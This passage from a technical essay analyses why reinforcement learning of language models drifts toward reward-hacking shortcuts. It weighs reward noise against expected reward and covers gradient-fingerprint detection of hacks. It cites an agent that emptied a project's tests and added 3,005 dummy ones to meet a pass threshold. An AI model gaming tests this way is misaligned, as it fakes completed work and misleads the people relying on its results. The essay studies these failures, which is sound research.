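| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
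| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

The smallest model shows the clearest case of hacking. With ordinary training, its win rate reached about 56% and then fell to 21%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The share of outputs whose advantage had the wrong sign grew during ordinary training but stayed much lower with SignCert-PO. This fits the sign-flip account but doesn't isolate sign flips as the cause, because SignCert-PO also holds back unusual outputs, which could help for other reasons. SignCert-PO made no real difference in one of the six comparisons.

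In one sense, noise is still the cause here. A reward model learns from a limited sample of human preferences, and a different sample would have given it different errors. In these experiments SignCert-PO helped most when the preference data were scarce. Training selects outputs with high scores, so their errors tend to be positive even if the errors average zero over all outputs. If a hundred equally good outputs each get a random score error with a standard deviation of 1, the one with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. A policy that learns to produce that output has found a shortcut that began as noise. But the error is fixed once the reward model is fixed, so this output will keep getting the highest reward however many more samples are drawn from the policy.

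### Short shortcuts and long solutions

Shortcuts are often shorter than valid solutions. An update based on an outcome reward sums a term for every token, so longer outputs tend to give noisier updates. If a shortcut takes a few lines and the valid solution takes thousands, the updates that favour the shortcut could be more consistent from one batch to the next.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much less work a shortcut can take. AI agents attempted 20 large software projects, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding the Kubernetes system in another programming language. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took some step towards cheating. These attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. In one Kubernetes run, the agent decided after about 25 steps that the real work was infeasible. It then wrote a build script that emptied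 the existing tests and added 3,005 dummy ones, just over the 3,000 passes the task required.

SWE-Marathon evaluates models without training them, so it can't show what an optimiser would have learned. None of the 132 submissions with a deliberate bypass earned any reward, so training on these results would have discouraged cheating. The token counts are also a poor measure of gradient noise, because a policy gradient adds up terms only for the tokens the model writes. The counts include everything the agent reads, often many times over, and models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens in the benchmark.

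Even if the shortcut's updates are less noisy, they aren't necessarily larger on average. The lower noise favours the shortcut only if something penalises inconsistent updates, which the optimiser could do. Adam, which is common in language-model training, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with noisy gradients move more slowly. If valid solutions and shortcuts depended on partly separate parameters, the policy might learn the shortcut first and then have little left to gain from the valid solution. This is a hypothesis about learning speed, though, and the shortcut's early lead lasts only if its average reward is at least about as high as the valid solution's.

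Length also affects the average reward directly. A solution with a hundred steps, each of which has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, succeeds only 37% of the time. A two-step shortcut with the same error rate per step succeeds 98% of the time. Training favours the shortcut here because of this difference in average reward, and the noise in the updates hardly matters.

### Which mechanisms need only noise

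Some of these mechanisms would still favour shortcuts if every output always received its average reward. Flaky tests would give a valid solution 0.8 and the shortcut 1.0, so training would still favour the shortcut. An error in a fixed reward model would also remain, as would the lower success rate of long solutions. These mechanisms work by changing the average reward, and they favour shortcuts most reliably under ordinary policy gradients.

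Without noise in the reward, the hot stove effect would disappear, and so would the distortion from GRPO's division in the example with the 0.3 shortcut. But the hot stove effect also requires a learner that stores averages, and the distortion requires partial credit and can favour either solution. Early commitment and the noisier updates of long solutions would remain, because they come from the random choice of outputs. Neither requires a difference in average reward. They can give a lead to a solution that is short or common at the start, which will sometimes be the shortcut. That lead is most likely to last when the two solutions earn nearly the same reward.

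## The opposing case: expected reward decides and noise sets the pace

According to the opposing view, training moves towards the strategy with the higher average reward, and noise only affects how long this takes. The case begins with a short calculation. Suppose the verifier adds a random error ξ to the true reward r(y), and the error averages zero for every output. The expected update is then

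E[(r(y) + ξ) · ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

because for any given output the error multiplies a fixed direction and averages out. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for REINFORCE. They study policies that train inside a learned simulation, where a model supplies the rewards. The noise adds at most some variance to the update, and this variance shrinks as the number of sampled outputs grows. With a fixed budget, it can therefore be better to buy many cheap, noisy scores than a few accurate ones. Sampling more doesn't remove systematic errors, though.

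Errors in a reward of 0 or 1 can't average zero for every output, because an error can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore models them as random flips. Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. Correct outputs then earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still moves in the same direction, but with a weaker signal.

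The one exception arises when training penalizes drift from a reference model, because the penalty stays the same when flips weaken the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy than it would with perfect rewards. For a reference policy that solves a problem 30% of the time, and the error rates above, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 64% if the penalty has a weight of 1, compared with nearly 100% for perfect rewards. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is negligible. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, which isn't the same as pulling it towards shortcuts.

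### Single outputs and whole strategies

Chauhan is right that the outcome reward doesn't separate a shortcut that passes from a valid solution that passes. But a policy can't produce only the honest attempts that succeed. Some of its attempts to solve the problem will fail, and the expected update depends on the average reward over all of them.

Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the shortcut always works, and the policy uses each strategy half the time. The average reward is 0.6, so every output that passes has an advantage of +0.4, whether it is honest or not, and every output that fails has an advantage of −0.6. The average advantage is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.4 for honest attempts and +0.4 for the shortcut. This clear difference favors the shortcut. Removing the noise would not change these averages, because honest attempts that each earned exactly 0.2 would still have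 an advantage of −0.4.

Expected reward is also a simpler explanation for Chauhan's onset table, in which hacking began earlier on harder problems. Honest attempts succeed less often on hard problems, so a reliable shortcut has a larger advantage in average reward.

However, the honest success rate can improve during training. Updates on failed attempts discourage whatever distinguishes them from successful ones, such as a particular algebra slip. If the policy learns to avoid these mistakes quickly, the average reward for honest attempts rises towards 1 and the shortcut's advantage shrinks. But if failed and successful attempts share most of their tokens, the same updates make all honest attempts less likely. The policy may get better at the task or switch to the shortcut, depending on which happens faster. This could be why only some of the models in the Countdown experiment learned to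 exploit the loophole.

### When both strategies always pass

Sometimes the average rewards are equal. For example, a recalled answer and a careful derivation might both give 117 every time. Something other than expected reward must then determine which one training favors.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple policy that gives each output a score called a logit. Raising an output's logit relative to the others makes that output more likely. If the outputs share no features and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, an output's logit grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage.

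Suppose a policy produces 5% shortcuts, 30% valid solutions and 65% failures. The average reward is 0.35.

| Type of output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.05 | 1 | +0.65 | +0.0325 |
| Valid solution | 0.30 | 1 | +0.65 | +0.195 |
| Failure | 0.65 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.2275 |

The valid solution gets six times the push of the shortcut, although both have the same advantage. If each type is a single output, the equation predicts that the shortcut's share first rises to almost 6%, because failures are disappearing, and then declines. By the time failures are down to 1%, valid solutions make up about 98% of outputs and shortcuts 1.4%. The type that starts out more likely comes to dominate. Noise doesn't cause this, because the calculation uses exact gradients. If the policy had started with 30% shortcuts and 5% valid solutions, the shortcut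 would have dominated instead.

The result depends on treating each type as a single output. Suppose the 30% is split among thirty different valid solutions with a probability of 1% each, while the shortcut is always the same few lines of code. Each valid solution then gets a push of only 0.0065, a fifth of the shortcut's, and the shortcut eventually wins. In the full equation of Shang and colleagues, outputs with similar features also push each other up, so thirty variations on one method would behave much like a single output, but thirty unrelated methods would not. Training could therefore favour shortcuts that always take the same form over more varied valid work.

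### Slow starts and sudden onsets

A strategy with a higher reward can also take a very long time to become dominant. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output is rare enough, a likelier but mediocre one can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. In one of their simulations, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre output was much likelier at the start, so training mostly increased its probability, and the best output became even rarer. Once the policy produced almost nothing but the mediocre output, the gradient nearly vanished. When the mediocre output also had a reward of −1, the policy converged directly on the best one. They take this as a warning about partial credit. A rare shortcut with a slightly higher reward than the valid solution may therefore never appear within a normal training run. Likewise, a common shortcut with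 a slightly lower reward can keep the policy from learning the valid solution.

The same equation can produce a sudden onset of hacking. If there are only two strategies, a shortcut with share s and honest work whose average reward is lower by d, the shortcut's share grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2d · [s(1 − s)]²

Because of the square, a rare shortcut grows extremely slowly. When it grows from 0.1% of outputs to 50%, the rise to 1% takes 89% of the time, and the rise from 10% to 50% takes about 1%. On a training chart, this would look much like the phase transition that Chauhan describes, even though the model contains no noise.

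These calculations apply to a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model, so they are better evidence of which quantities matter than of how many training steps learning would take.

### Rate, not fate

Rad and colleagues built a similar theory specifically for GRPO with an unreliable verifier. They group the outputs for a prompt into recurring types, such as different solution methods, and describe how the shares of these types change with the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

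dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of all types. A type spreads if its fitness is above average. Under GRPO, the fitness of a type is its share times its advantage, the same product as in the analysis by Shang and colleagues.

The quality of the verifier enters through Youden's index, J. This is the true-positive rate (the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts) minus the false-positive rate (the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts). A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. There are three regimes:

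- If J is positive, incorrect outputs die out.
- If J is zero, training has no systematic direction.
- If J is negative, incorrect outputs take over.

Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as it does with a perfect verifier. Late in training, the kind of error matters. Cutting the remaining share of incorrect outputs to a tenth takes about three times as long if the verifier never rejects a correct output, and ten times as long if it sometimes does. Small groups of samples add random fluctuations, which the researchers compare to genetic drift, and larger groups reduce them. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy changes the endpoint to a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs.

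How the theory applies to shortcuts depends on the kind of shortcut. One that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning counts as correct, so J does not distinguish it from a valid solution. It competes with the valid solutions, and the theory predicts that the type of correct solution with the largest initial share will eventually crowd out the others. This agrees with the example of 5% shortcuts and 30% valid solutions.

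The main simplification in Rad and colleagues' theory is that the verifier is equally likely to accept every type of incorrect output. This becomes a problem for shortcuts that produce a wrong result and fool the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of valid solutions, and 5% of incorrect outputs are shortcuts that always pass, while the rest always fail. The true-positive rate is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, so J is 0.75 and the theory predicts that incorrect outputs will die out. But the shortcut earns an average reward of 1.0, while valid solutions earn only 0.8. As ordinary failures disappear, shortcuts make up a growing share of the remaining incorrect outputs. Once that share exceeds 80%, J turns negative, and it eventually approaches −0.2, so the shortcut displaces valid solutions despite the high initial J.

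A shortcut with the highest expected reward could still take a very long time to win. Suppose the policy starts with 40% valid solutions, 3% shortcuts and 57% ordinary failures. If each type is again a single output whose logit grows with its probability times its advantage, valid solutions soon pass 80%, while the shortcut's share falls below 1%. The shortcut then recovers, but overtaking the valid solution takes more than a hundred times as long as the valid solution took to reach 80%. A normal run might end long before that. Expected reward therefore does decide the eventual winner in this example, but it has to be measured for each strategy, because a single figure for the verifier's accuracy can hide a shortcut that earns more reward on average than valid solutions do.

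### Simpler or just more likely

Another explanation for ties is that training favours whatever is easiest to learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of this kind in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the real reasoning and that, on the training problems, it predicts the reward so well that the reasoning adds nothing to the prediction. They conclude from this that outcome rewards bias training towards representations that encode the shortcut and leave out the reasoning.

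The theorem shows that a shortcut-based representation can earn the full reward, but the claim that training will favour it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result weakens if the shortcut is hard to learn or the real reasoning is simple. In the Countdown task, for example, it isn't obvious that rewriting a test file is easier than finding an arithmetic expression.

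Their measure of difficulty also doesn't fit the situation well. It is the number of examples a model would need to learn something from random initial parameters, but reinforcement learning of language models starts after extensive training on text. In their own experiment, the shortcut is to apply the usual order of operations after the prompt has redefined it. This is easy for the model because the usual order is so common in its training text. Something else would be easy for a model trained on text with different conventions. The apparent preference for simplicity may therefore be a preference for what the model already tends to do.

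The same ambiguity affects the experiments on six language models in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In the first test, the models could either write out their reasoning before the answer or give only the answer, and both formats earned the same reward. Every run ended with answers only, which the paper calls the cognitive shortcut. A cleaner test offered three mutually exclusive formats with equal rewards. The easiest was to put the final answer in a box, and the hardest required separate, labelled blocks for reasoning and answer. Every run settled on the easiest format.

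The rewards for the two harder formats stayed at their initial level throughout, and Sanyal and colleagues write that the policy never explored them. If the models hardly ever produced these formats, training had little to reinforce, however simple or complex the formats were. Starting probability also helps explain why larger rewards had so little effect. In another experiment, the reward for the hardest format was four times the reward for the easiest, and the models still learned the easiest first. A reward four times as large doesn't make up the difference if a format starts out forty times rarer.

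One of their results, however, makes it unlikely that the models were already giving mostly bare answers. The models found the answer-only shortcut under a weak penalty for drift from the original policy but not under a strong one, so the shortcut required a large change in behaviour. But a policy that goes from 20% to 100% use of a format has also changed a lot. The relevant question is whether bare answers started out more likely than each alternative. A direct test would begin with a model that uses the hard format 60% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. If training still led the model to the easy format, simplicity would matter independently of how common each format was at the start.

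Sanyal and colleagues also come close to Chauhan's argument at one point. When the policy could choose its format, accuracy was usually lower than when the reward required written reasoning. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 85.5% instead of 92.4% on grade-school maths problems. They suggest that the policy gives up the high-variance gradient from correctness for the steadier gradient from the format. Of the results here, this accuracy gap also fits worst with the idea that expected reward decides, since reasoning seems to have been worth a few points of accuracy. However, their experiments do not vary the noise, only the format, the size of the reward and the penalty. Even without noise, a common format with a slightly lower reward can beat a rare one for a long time, as the mediocre output did in the simulation.

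### Equal weight, different direction

Chauhan's phrase "indistinguishable by gradient signal alone" is also wrong if taken literally. The advantage sets only an output's weight in the update. The direction, ∇ log π(y | x), depends on the output itself, so two outputs with equal weights can change the model in different ways.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use these directions to detect hacking. For each response, they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to a small set of parameters added to five of the model's layers. They compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length one, which leaves only its direction. An algorithm then sorts these "fingerprints" into two clusters without any labels showing which responses are hacks. To label the clusters, they have a strong language model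 inspect the 16 most typical responses in each.

The researchers tested the method on maths and programming problems that had the answer hidden in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic questions that the model could guess. In maths and programming, a response counted as a hack if the model got the answer right with the correct hint and wrong with a false one. For the logic questions, another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The table gives approximate F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks how early the model can give the rewarded answer. The text monitor is a language model that reads the response.

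| Method | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | 80% | 80% |
| TRACE | 60% | 60% |
| Text monitor | 40% | 10% |

In maths, the fingerprints reached about 75% after ten training steps, while TRACE and the text monitor reached at most 53% and 43% early in training. The fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size. The comparison somewhat favours the fingerprints, since the other two methods use no labelled examples. But the separation doesn't seem to come from response length or gradient size, as Wang and colleagues found no clear difference between hacks and other responses in either.

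The fingerprints are also useful for training. When the researchers fine-tuned a partly trained model on correct responses that the fingerprints marked as honest, its true accuracy on the programming problems was 23.3%, compared with 15.9% when they used a random selection of correct responses.

An ordinary policy-gradient update gives both passing outputs the same positive weight and moves the model toward both, so it doesn't use the information in this way. A perfectly consistent outcome reward would also give them equal weights, so noise isn't the cause. If a shortcut and a valid solution had the same gradient, every update would change their log-probabilities by the same amount, at least for small steps, so identical gradients couldn't explain how the shortcut becomes more likely relative to the valid solution.

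## What a figure for reward variance measures

Chauhan's mechanism rests on two reward variances from the first 50 steps of training, 0.1770 for the outcome reward and 0.0018 for the step-level reward. How these figures relate to shortcuts depends on which of three quantities "variance" refers to.

*Reward variance* is how much the reward differs across the outputs a policy produces. *Reward noise* is the variation in the reward for the same output, as with a flaky test. *Gradient variance* is how much the estimated update differs across samples of outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in a footnote to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that their reward variance isn't the variance of gradient estimates, which is the more common meaning in reinforcement learning.

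### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance, which Yang and colleagues applied to the gradient, also connects reward variance with reward noise. For a reward R and an output y,

Var(R) = Var(E[R | y]) + E[Var(R | y)]

The first term, the signal, is the variance of the outputs' average rewards. The second, the noise, is the variance of the reward for a fixed output, averaged over outputs. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and flaky tests reject a correct program one time in five. Correct programs earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones earn 0. The signal term is 0.16, the noise term is 0.08, and the total is 0.24.

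If the verifier is deterministic, the noise term is zero and all of the reward variance comes from differences between outputs. A language model used as the verifier can give different verdicts on the same output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) analyzes this case. If the verifier accepts an output with probability μ, the noise for that output is μ(1 − μ), or 0.16 at an acceptance rate of 80%. The gradient variance includes this noise multiplied by the squared length of ∇ log π. Averaging five yes-or-no checks with the same acceptance rate would cut the noise from 0.16 to 0.032 if their errors were independent, and by less if they tend to make errors together.

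Even the signal term may have little to do with shortcuts. In the earlier example, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the shortcut always works, and the policy uses each half the time. The total variance is again 0.24, this time with a verifier that never changes its verdict. Of that, 0.16 comes from the difference between the two strategies' average rewards and 0.08 from the mixed results of honest attempts. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the variance in a similar way but groups outputs by their reasoning, so its within-group term measures how much the final answer varies after the same reasoning.

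Total reward variance can also be large when almost none of it comes from the feature of interest. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) analyses a reward that requires both the right format and the right answer. If 90% of outputs have the right format and half of the answers are correct, then by its formula, 91% of the variance comes from differences among correctly formatted outputs. Similarly, if valid solutions and shortcuts both always pass, all the variance comes from the difference between passing and failing outputs, and it stays the same whatever the mix of valid solutions and shortcuts among those that pass.

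### What 0.1770 and 0.0018 could mean

When a reward is either 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A success rate of about 23% or 77% therefore gives a variance of 0.177 even without noise. The lower rate would be unremarkable early in training, since in Chauhan's second study the same model solved 18% of competition problems before training.

It also matters whether Chauhan measured the variance within groups or across a whole batch. If a model always solves 23% of the problems and never solves the rest, the variance across the batch is again 0.177, but the eight rewards in each group are equal, so GRPO makes no update. A batch variance of 0.177 can therefore occur with or without a useful training signal.

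The size of the gap may come from the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten doesn't change which output is better, but it divides the variance by a hundred, so 0.1770 becomes about 0.0018. There is no evidence that the scales differed in this way, but without knowing them we can't tell whether a reward is less noisy or just on a smaller scale.

GRPO cancels such a change of scale, because it divides each advantage by a standard deviation that has shrunk by the same factor. (Without that division, smaller rewards act like a lower learning rate, and Adam largely compensates for this too.) In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) shows that this effect can be strong. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent earned 10 for completing the task, plus a small reward at each step if its prediction of the next observation was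 better than its previous prediction. In a group where every attempt failed, most of the differences in reward came from the small reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled them up to the usual size of advantages.

Wang tried three weights for the small prediction reward, from 0.1 down to 0.01. For the same behaviour, that drop in weight cuts the reward's variance a hundredfold, about the same factor as Chauhan's gap. The largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9 with no trend. In all three runs, the agents' predictions became nearly perfect, but the final success rate was at most 1%. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as without the prediction reward. The division fully cancels the weight only when the prediction reward dominates the other differences within the group, such as penalties for invalid actions.

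### How many samples it takes

Variance does matter when one tries to tell from samples which of two solution types earns more. Suppose their average rewards differ by a gap δ, each type's rewards have variance σ², and there are n samples of each. The standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). For the gap to be twice the standard error,

n = 8σ²/δ²

The table applies this formula to Chauhan's figures, on the generous assumption that they describe the spread within each type.

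| Reward variance | Gap between average rewards | Samples needed of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1770 | 0.1 | 142 |
| 0.0018 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.0018 | 0.0101 | 142 |
| Either | 0 | No number is enough |

The gradient-signal argument is strongest in the first two rows, where the gap is the same but the step-level reward needs two samples and the outcome reward needs 142. In the third row, the gap has shrunk in proportion to the standard deviation, so the benefit disappears entirely. In the last row, the verifier gives both types the same average reward, so reducing the noise can't help. If the step-level verifier gives the shortcut a slightly higher average reward, the gap is negative, and low variance lets the policy learn the wrong preference from very few samples.

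142 samples is also a small number for a training run. Even with only one group of eight outputs per step, a policy would have produced 8,800 outputs by step 1,100, the earliest onset of hacking in Chauhan's table. If a fifth of those were attempts at the hardest problems, split evenly between the two strategies, there would be 880 of each, enough to detect a gap of about 0.04. The calculation is rough, because the policy changes during training and an optimiser doesn't run significance tests. But it suggests that with a variance of 0.177, only a fairly small difference could go undetected for that long.

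### Reward variance as the learning signal

Razin and colleagues argue that training needs high reward variance, which is nearly the opposite of Chauhan's view. They define this variance, for a given prompt, policy and reward model, as the average squared difference between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still give all the likely outputs almost the same score.

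Their main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound uses the variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. C depends on the chosen increase, the maximum output length, the penalty for drift and how sensitive the network is to its parameters. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

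The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks as reward variance falls. If all the likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, shifting probability among them barely changes the average. A small gradient could still grow quickly once the policy starts to move, so to prove that training is slow, Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink. This keeps the parameters close to where they started for a long time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a fixed score for each output, so its reward variance consists entirely of the signal term and includes no noise.

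The main experiment used seven different rewards to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The "true" reward came from a strong existing reward model, which stood in for human judgement. Five of the seven rewards were models trained on its preferences, using different mixtures of data. The sixth ranked outputs exactly as the true reward did but with the scores squeezed together, and the seventh was the true reward. After normalisation to a common scale, reward variance ranged from 0.111 for the squeezed version to 0.630 for one of the learned models. The table gives the correlation between each property and the increase in reward after one pass through the training prompts.

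| Property of the reward | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on outputs from other models | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Seven rewards is a small sample for a correlation, and the squeezed reward was designed to be accurate but slow, which helps explain the negative correlations. Still, training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and it can fall as the policy starts to exploit their errors.

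A second experiment, with public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, distinguishes more clearly between how fast a policy learns and whether it learns the right thing. One of these models produced the highest reward variance for every policy, and the training reward rose fastest with it. But its rankings were inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. High reward variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

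Razin and colleagues compare rewards only after putting them on the same scale, so applying their theorem directly to Chauhan's figure is no safer than Chauhan's own inference. Applied that way, the low figure would be a disadvantage for the step-level reward, since a 98-fold lower variance makes the minimum training time about 4.6 times longer. Razin and colleagues also report that scaling up the rewards didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and larger rewards amplify both the gradient and the noise.

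For 0/1 rewards without noise, the expected update before GRPO's division is the reward variance, p(1 − p), times the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded outputs, where p is the success rate. If the contrast stays the same, the squared size of this update grows with the square of the reward variance, while the gradient variance from a single output grows roughly in proportion to the reward variance. The ratio of squared signal to sampling noise is therefore highest at a success rate of 50%, where the reward variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. The outcome reward in Chauhan's run had a variance of 0.177, or 71% of that maximum, so it may have given a comparatively clear gradient. But this gradient distinguishes success from failure, which needn't help to tell shortcuts from valid solutions.

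In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result. For N outputs and a success rate p below 25% or above 75%, they bound the signal-to-noise ratio by 4N · p(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Their method first samples a few outputs per problem and drops problems where all succeed or all fail. They report training two to six times faster, but in September 2025 they added a notice that they were investigating an issue that might change the results. Leng and colleagues also favour problems with a success rate near 50%, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses the bound from Razin and colleagues to justify spending more samples on high-variance problems.

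People who want high variance can misread the number too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares scores for single criteria, such as following instructions, with a weighted average over all criteria. The reward variance was 0.20 for two of the single criteria and 0.10 for the average, and the paper treats the higher figure as a more discriminating signal. But averaging scores that don't fully agree in itself lowers their variance. The comparison also doesn't show how much of either figure is noise from the language model that assigned the scores.

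### Adding noise on purpose

If noise itself were harmful, adding more should make training worse. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added a small random number to every reward before GRPO calculated the advantages. In the main experiments, this noise was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The table shows the test accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters, using the normal noise, which performed better.

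| Test | Ordinary GRPO | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| MATH, competition problems | 48.01% | 52.55% |
| Geometry3K, geometry with diagrams | 43.10% | 44.67% |

With noise, the models reached a higher accuracy in 1,000 steps than ordinary GRPO did in 9,000. Models from the Llama and Mistral families also improved on GSM8K. In tests with normally distributed noise, a fifth of the main standard deviation gave only a limited improvement, and ten times the main standard deviation could hurt performance. The noise had no visible effect when the original reward was a continuous score from a reward model.

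Like Timor and colleagues, Wei and colleagues prove that such noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, though their proof omits GRPO's division. They then add the variance of the noise to the reward variance in the theorem from Razin and colleagues and conclude that training can be faster. This step is wrong because random numbers with a mean of zero don't change any output's average reward, so they contribute nothing to the variance in the theorem. Even if they did, the effect would be small. Uniform noise of ±0.05 has a variance of about 0.0008, and adding that to 0.177 would shorten the minimum time by less than 0.2%.

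The effect more likely comes from groups with equal rewards. If all eight outputs are correct, ordinary GRPO makes no update. With the noise, it divides eight tiny random differences by their own standard deviation, so the outputs get advantages of around +1 or −1 at random. These advantages average zero and carry no information about which output is better. Wei and colleagues suggest that the random updates keep the policy exploring and help it leave flat regions, but their experiments don't establish why accuracy improves and didn't measure shortcuts. The result is evidence against the general idea that a noisier reward makes a worse model, but it doesn't show whether noise changes the mix of shortcuts and valid solutions.

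### The ratio of signal to noise

A defender of the gradient-signal argument could accept all this and reply that the relevant measure is the ratio of signal to noise, not raw variance. A step-level reward might separate valid solutions from shortcuts by a gap that is large relative to the reward's spread, even if both the gap and the spread are small.

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It treats a right answer with flawed reasoning as a random flip of the true reward, and multiplies every advantage in a group by the estimated correlation between observed and true rewards. With a flip rate of 10%, a group with four successes out of eight gets a weight of 0.8, while a group with one success gets 0.42. On four mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 49.7%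 accuracy with this weighting, compared with 46.3% for ordinary GRPO.

Their weights are of limited help to the defender. For a given flip rate, the method gives the most weight to groups whose rewards are evenly split, which are also the groups with the highest reward variance. The model also assumes that flaws occur at random. If the policy can learn to produce a particular kind of flawed solution, the error is systematic, and weighting the whole group cannot remove it because the flawed and sound solutions still have the same advantage.

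Measuring the ratio for the gradient itself is harder but possible. In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) divide the gradient variance by the squared size of the average gradient, because raw variance isn't comparable between methods whose gradients differ in size. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the ratio of noise to signal was about 17,400 with PPO, 14,300 with GRPO and 13,400 with their own baseline. Training worked with all three, so even this much noise in individual gradient samples doesn't prevent learning. The defender would need a comparison that varies the verifier and keeps the training method the same, but these figures all come from the same verifier.

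A theoretical prediction isn't a safe substitute for the measurement. *Option-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write code for unfamiliar software libraries by treating groups of tokens as larger decisions, predicted a signal-to-noise ratio about 4.5 times as high as GRPO's. The measured ratio was about 1.5 times as high at the end of training. The gap between the two methods grew over the more than 18,000 steps tracked, so a measurement from the first steps would have shown a smaller difference. The exact gradient variance is impractical to compute for large models, but *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates it from the running averages that Adam already keeps.

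To support the reply, one would first score the same stored outputs several times with each verifier to measure the reward noise directly. A separate check, like the one in the Countdown experiment, would then sort the outputs into valid solutions, shortcuts and failures. One could then compare the verifiers by the gap between the average rewards of valid solutions and shortcuts, divided by the standard deviation within each type. For the gradient, one would have to measure the part of the update that makes valid solutions more likely relative to shortcuts, because an overall signal-to-noise ratio mostly reflects how well the update separates successes from failures. These measurements would have to continue until hacking begins and cover several seeds.

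Even if the step-level reward had a much better ratio, the reason could be a larger gap rather than less noise. One way to test which it is would be to train without GRPO's division and add zero-mean random noise to the step-level scores until their spread matches that of the outcome reward on the same scale. This would not change the gap. If noise causes hacking, the shortcuts should then appear about as early as they do with the outcome reward.

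## Experiments with faulty verifiers and harder problems

Several groups have run a cruder version of this test. They took a task with a reliable verifier, deliberately made the verifier less reliable, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on clean rewards.

### Random flips

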